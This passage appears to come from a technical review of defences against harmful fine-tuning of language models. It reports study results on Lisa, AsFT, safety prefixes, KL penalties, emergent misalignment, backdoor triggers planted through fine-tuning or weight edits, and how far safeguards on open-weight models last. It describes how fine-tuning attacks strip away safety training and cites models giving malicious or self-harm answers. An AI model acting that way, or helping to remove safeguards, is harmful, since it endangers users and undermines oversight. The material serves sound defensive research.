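Most tests of the three defences use models from 2023 and 2024, but Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) included Qwen 3.5 when they compared Lisa with six other defences in *Beyond Average Safety*. They first trained each model on BeaverTails safety examples, then on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. The table gives harmful scores, averaged here over film reviews, news topics and mathematics.

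| Model | As released | After BeaverTails safety training | Standard fine-tuning | Lisa | AsFT | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 43.0% | 35.0% | 57.6% | 51.0% | 36.4% | 34.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43.4% | 54.6% | 67.4% | 61.5% | 53.5% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 78.6% | 90.6% | 87.8% | 79.9% | 78.5% |

Lisa lowered the harmful score by three to seven points, much less than in the 2024 tests. The benefit was no bigger on Qwen-3.5-4B when a smaller share of the data was harmful. With 5% harmful data mixed into the film reviews, the score was 39.5% with Lisa and 42.5% without.

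The second and third columns are more useful for judging Lisa than its own results. Training on BeaverTails safety examples made two of the three released models more harmful, and raised Llama's score by 23 points. Lisa's poor results on well-aligned chat models had already suggested that its usual safety data is worse than the training those models come with, but these scores are much more direct evidence. A provider with a modern chat model should probably not run Lisa on BeaverTails.

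AsFT, which penalises weight changes outside the alignment direction, and the team's own method both kept models about as harmful as they were after the BeaverTails stage. AsFT did this partly by learning less. On Qwen-3.5-4B, its mathematics accuracy was 13.8%, compared with 63.3% for standard fine-tuning, 29.0% for Lisa and 26.7% for the team's method. On the other two models, Lisa scored higher on mathematics than standard fine-tuning, as it had on Mistral in 2024.

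Entesari and Fazlyab argue that a defence should limit how many safety examples get worse, because an average can hide failures. Suppose the loss rises by 0.4 on ten safety examples in a hundred and stays the same on the rest. The average rise is only 0.04. Their rule allows at most 5% of examples to get worse by more than 0.1. Training cannot follow the gradient of a yes-or-no count, so they replace the count with a ramp. If $\Delta_i$ is the rise in loss on safety example $i$, the constraint becomes

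$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(1 + 10(\Delta_i - 0.1),\, 0\big) \le 0.05$$

When an ordinary training step would move the model too fast towards this limit, the method subtracts just enough of the constraint's gradient to slow it down. Training takes about twice as long.

At these settings the ramp simplifies to $\max(10\Delta_i, 0)$, so the constraint requires the average rise, counting improvements as zero, to stay below 0.005. The good results may come more from this very tight limit than from counting failures, and a test against an equally tight average limit would settle the question.

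### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can make a model harmful even when the training data contains no harmful requests. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer ordinary programming questions with code that contained hidden security flaws. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and one suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday question. This spread of bad behaviour from a narrow training set to unrelated topics is called emergent misalignment.

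Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared ways of preventing it during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on four datasets of subtly bad answers, about code, law, medicine and security, using 5,400 examples from each. GPT-4o-mini graded the model's answers to 24 open-ended questions and to held-out questions from the training domain. The defences were:

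- **A KL penalty** on divergence from the original model, over the customer's data, with a weight of 0.1.
- **A persona vector**, which is a direction in the model's internal activations that separates answers written under an "evil" prompt from answers written under a helpful one. The provider adds it to the activations during training, so that training has less reason to push the weights that way, and leaves it out afterwards.
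- **Inoculation prompting**, with a system prompt that called the model evil and malicious.
- **Extra harmless data**, general instructions with good answers, amounting to 5% of the customer's file. The team tried both a random selection and a chosen one.

A fifth method, a penalty on changes in internal activations, had almost no effect. The table shows averages across the four datasets. Each result comes from a single run.

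| Method | Misaligned answers, general questions | Incoherent answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, trained domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Random harmless data | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Chosen harmless data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

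Kaczér and colleagues count a high figure in the last column as a success, because it means the model learned what the customer's data taught. A provider that doesn't want to host a model giving bad medical advice would count it as a failure, and would prefer the KL penalty or the persona vector.

The KL penalty did poorly on a harmless task, a set of algebra problems the team wrote in which the symbols swap meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. Standard fine-tuning raised accuracy on the three harder levels from almost zero to between 30% and 38%, but with the KL penalty it stayed at 0% or 1%. The team's explanation is that the penalty resists every change alike, and the original model assigns almost no probability to the right answers here. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the penalty did not reduce accuracy, which was 44.6% against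 41.6% for standard fine-tuning.

The loss as written does not fully explain a total failure to learn. Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability $q$. Before training, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log q$ and the penalty is zero. If the model learns to give that token with certainty, the cross-entropy loss falls to zero and the KL divergence rises to $-\log q$. The penalty is a tenth of that divergence, so the total loss falls by 90%, and training should still favour learning the token, if more slowly. Perhaps the penalty was stronger in practice than the formula suggests, as would happen if the code summed it over an answer's tokens but averaged the cross-entropy loss. A provider that uses such a penalty should check its real strength on a task that contradicts the model's habits.

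Adding harmless data blocked no learning on any of these tasks. Kaczér and colleagues prefer it for that reason, but they found that the choice of data matters, since adding more randomly chosen examples made answers less coherent. To choose, they compute the average loss $L_{\text{mis}}$ of several deliberately misaligned models on each candidate answer, along with the aligned model's loss $L_{\text{aligned}}$, and rank candidates by

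$$\frac{L_{\text{mis}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps very low losses from dominating the ranking. A high score marks an answer that an aligned model would readily write and a misaligned one would not. For each test, the misaligned models had trained on the other three domains, which imitates a provider that has never seen the customer's kind of data. Scoring the candidates is a one-off cost that every later job can share.

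Many of the top-ranked answers were refusals, and the team removed them because they made the model incoherent on general questions. The safety data in Lisa and the prefix method consists largely or entirely of safe answers to harmful requests, so it may be the wrong kind for this problem. The constrained objective also seems poorly suited, because insecure code and bad legal advice can begin exactly like good answers, and protecting the first five tokens would leave the harmful part free to change. These are only predictions, since Kaczér and colleagues tested none of the three defences.

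### Attacks at other stages

Li and colleagues tested defences on small recent models, including against attacks the defences were not built for. Their test of Lisa used 2,000 film-review examples, with 200 harmful ones mixed in. Lisa lowered the harmful score from 89.0% to 78.5% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 90.0% to 77.5% on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Accuracy was between 53% and 55% with and without Lisa. Random guessing would score about 50% on this two-label task, so the models had learned almost nothing from the customer's data, and the test cannot show how much Lisa reduces accuracy.

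Researchers tested the safety prefix against an attacker who edits a model's weights directly so that a trigger word changes how it labels a text. They gave three base models the prefix training before making the edits. In the case where the edit had worked best, prefix training cut its success rate from 40.0% to zero. In another case, it raised the success rate from zero to 14.8%. Putting the secret string in the input changed the success rate by at most 3.7 percentage points, so any benefit came from the extra training and not from the string.

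The prefix method had no effect against an attack on the embedding layer, which turns each input token into numbers. All three trigger words still worked every time on all three models, and Vaccine did no better. This is unsurprising, since learning to refuse harmful requests teaches a model nothing about a trigger that flips the label on a film review.

Repairs made after training were unreliable too. Li and colleagues used fine-tuning to plant a hidden trigger for harmful answers, then applied Safe LoRA, which projects the update onto safer directions. The trigger's success rate fell from 62% to 36% on the base version of Qwen3-4B and from 80% to 70% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but stayed at 100% on a one-billion-parameter Llama. Antidote, which prunes weights it identifies as harmful, raised one base model's rate of harmful answers without the trigger from 4% to 88%.

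### Missing comparisons and measured combinations

The main comparisons of the other two defences, by An and colleagues, Entesari and Fazlyab, Lu and colleagues, and Kaczér and colleagues, all left out the safety prefix, perhaps because it requires a change to every test request as well as to the training. The groups that tested it mostly compared it with safety examples without the prefix. Ranking it against Lisa or the constrained objective therefore means comparing percentages from different models, data and judges, which is close to guesswork.

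Some combinations have been tested. The 2024 Lisa paper reports that Lisa worked better on a model already hardened with Vaccine, and on filtered data, than it did alone. Li and colleagues also call Vaccine and Lisa complementary, but they ran them separately, so the evidence for the pairing is still the 2024 result.

Warm-up improved the constrained objective in most of Qi and colleagues' tests, but recovery training did not improve it consistently. Defences that work alone may therefore not work better together. None of these groups combined the safety prefix with either of the other two defences.

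### Fine-tuning services in December 2026

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that prompted much of this research. It stopped accepting new customers on 7 May 2026, and in July it cut off organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and all their fine-tuned versions will shut down on 14 January 2027.

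Until then, OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories, including violence, hate, self-harm and advice on illegal acts, according to its customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories were responsible. Customers choose from OpenAI's training methods and do not write their own loss. The guide mentions no defence that acts during training.

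Testing the finished model catches some problems that screening the data would miss. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on just ten harmless questions and answers until they overfitted. One went from refusing 74% of harmful requests to refusing 6%, and the other from 100% to 22%. A filter would find nothing harmful in the data, but almost any test of the finished models would reveal the damage. Testing can also miss harm that screening would catch, as with An and colleagues' triggered models, which refused nearly every direct request. A provider that relies on testing alone remains open to that kind of data, which is where a defence during training would add most.

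Two features of OpenAI's service would complicate such a defence. Customers can fine-tune a model that they have already fine-tuned. If the provider used that model as the reference for the constrained objective or drift limit, the model could move a little further from its original safety training with each job. The provider would have to keep the original model as the reference, which would probably make it harder for customers to build on earlier jobs. OpenAI also lets customers use the checkpoints from the last three epochs, so a defence would have to hold at all three.

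Other companies sell more direct access to training. Thinking Machines, an AI company, offers Tinker, which InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes as a service for fine-tuning open-weight models. Thinking Machines manages the hardware, and the customer's program directs the training. The company's *Loss Functions* explains that customers can write any differentiable loss, though this requires an extra pass through the model. Fireworks AI's *Loss Functions* describes the same option in its training service.

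The host cannot force a customer who controls the loss to use any of the three defences. Such a customer could leave out the constrained objective and Lisa's penalty, which are terms in the loss. The host could still screen the data, test the fine-tuned model and add a prefix to requests it serves itself. It has less reason to do so, because the models are open and an attacker could train them elsewhere.

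The same freedom is useful to a careful customer. Without the provider's cooperation, a company that fine-tunes an open model on its own support conversations could write the constrained objective as a custom loss, with the original model's probabilities as the reference, and warm up the learning rate.

### Reinforcement fine-tuning

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a method for customers who want to train a model on scores instead of example answers. The customer writes a grader, a program or prompt that scores answers. For each prompt in the customer's file, the platform has the model write several answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI supported this only for its reasoning model o4-mini, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the fine-tuned versions of o4-mini.

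All three defences would need changes for reinforcement fine-tuning. The customer's file contains no answers for the provider to screen, and a grader that rewards compliance could cause harm. With the constrained objective, the provider could no longer compute the aligned model's token probabilities once in advance, because the model being trained writes new answers during training. However, this training has a real reward, so the provider could apply the full KL penalty from which Qi and colleagues derived their loss.

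Kaczér and colleagues ran a small test of how such measures affect learning, training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on school mathematics. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without any defence and to 87.7% with a KL penalty. Alternating the reinforcement learning with batches of harmless example answers gave 91.3% when those answers made up 5% of the data and 93.7% when they made up 20%. This is two-state training without a drift limit, so a version of Lisa would probably not stop a model from learning by reinforcement. Inoculation prompting did not reduce accuracy either, at 91.0%. The persona vector, which was very effective against emergent misalignment, left accuracy at 66.0% at low strength and lowered it to 38.3% at high strength. These figures measure only how well the models learned a harmless task, and no one has tested how safe any of the three defences would keep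 a model under a harmful grader.

### Open weights

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights decides how to train it, so the developer must build in any defence before release. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviews fifteen such methods. Most try to make harmful behaviour hard to learn, and the others try to make the model lose its general ability if someone trains it on harmful data. Each is designed to withstand a limited attack, such as a small disturbance to the weights or a short simulated training run, and nothing enforces the protection once training goes beyond that.

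To test this, they applied six of the methods, including Vaccine, to four open models. They then fine-tuned each protected model at three learning rates on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, or 3,375 steps, and scored its harmfulness from 0 to 1 at 21 points during training. All 72 protected models ended more harmful than they started, by an average of 0.37. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six protected models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected model ended at 0.528.

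The harmfulness score of Llama 2 with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393 during the attack, and its general ability improved. The best result came from a method called VAA on the model Zephyr, which never scored above 0.069. However, VAA had already lowered that model's general ability. Before the attack, it scored 42.5% on a set of general knowledge and reasoning questions, against 66.4% for the unprotected version. In some other runs, harmfulness rose while general ability fell, which leaves the attacker with a less capable model. Each run used a single random seed. The attack also lasted only three epochs, so VAA might have failed later.

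The six methods do not include the constrained objective, the safety prefix or Lisa, which all need the provider to control the customer's training. A hosted service has a similar problem, since the constrained objective and Lisa may both protect less well over longer runs. But the provider can cap the number of steps and measure how well its defence works at that cap before selling the service.
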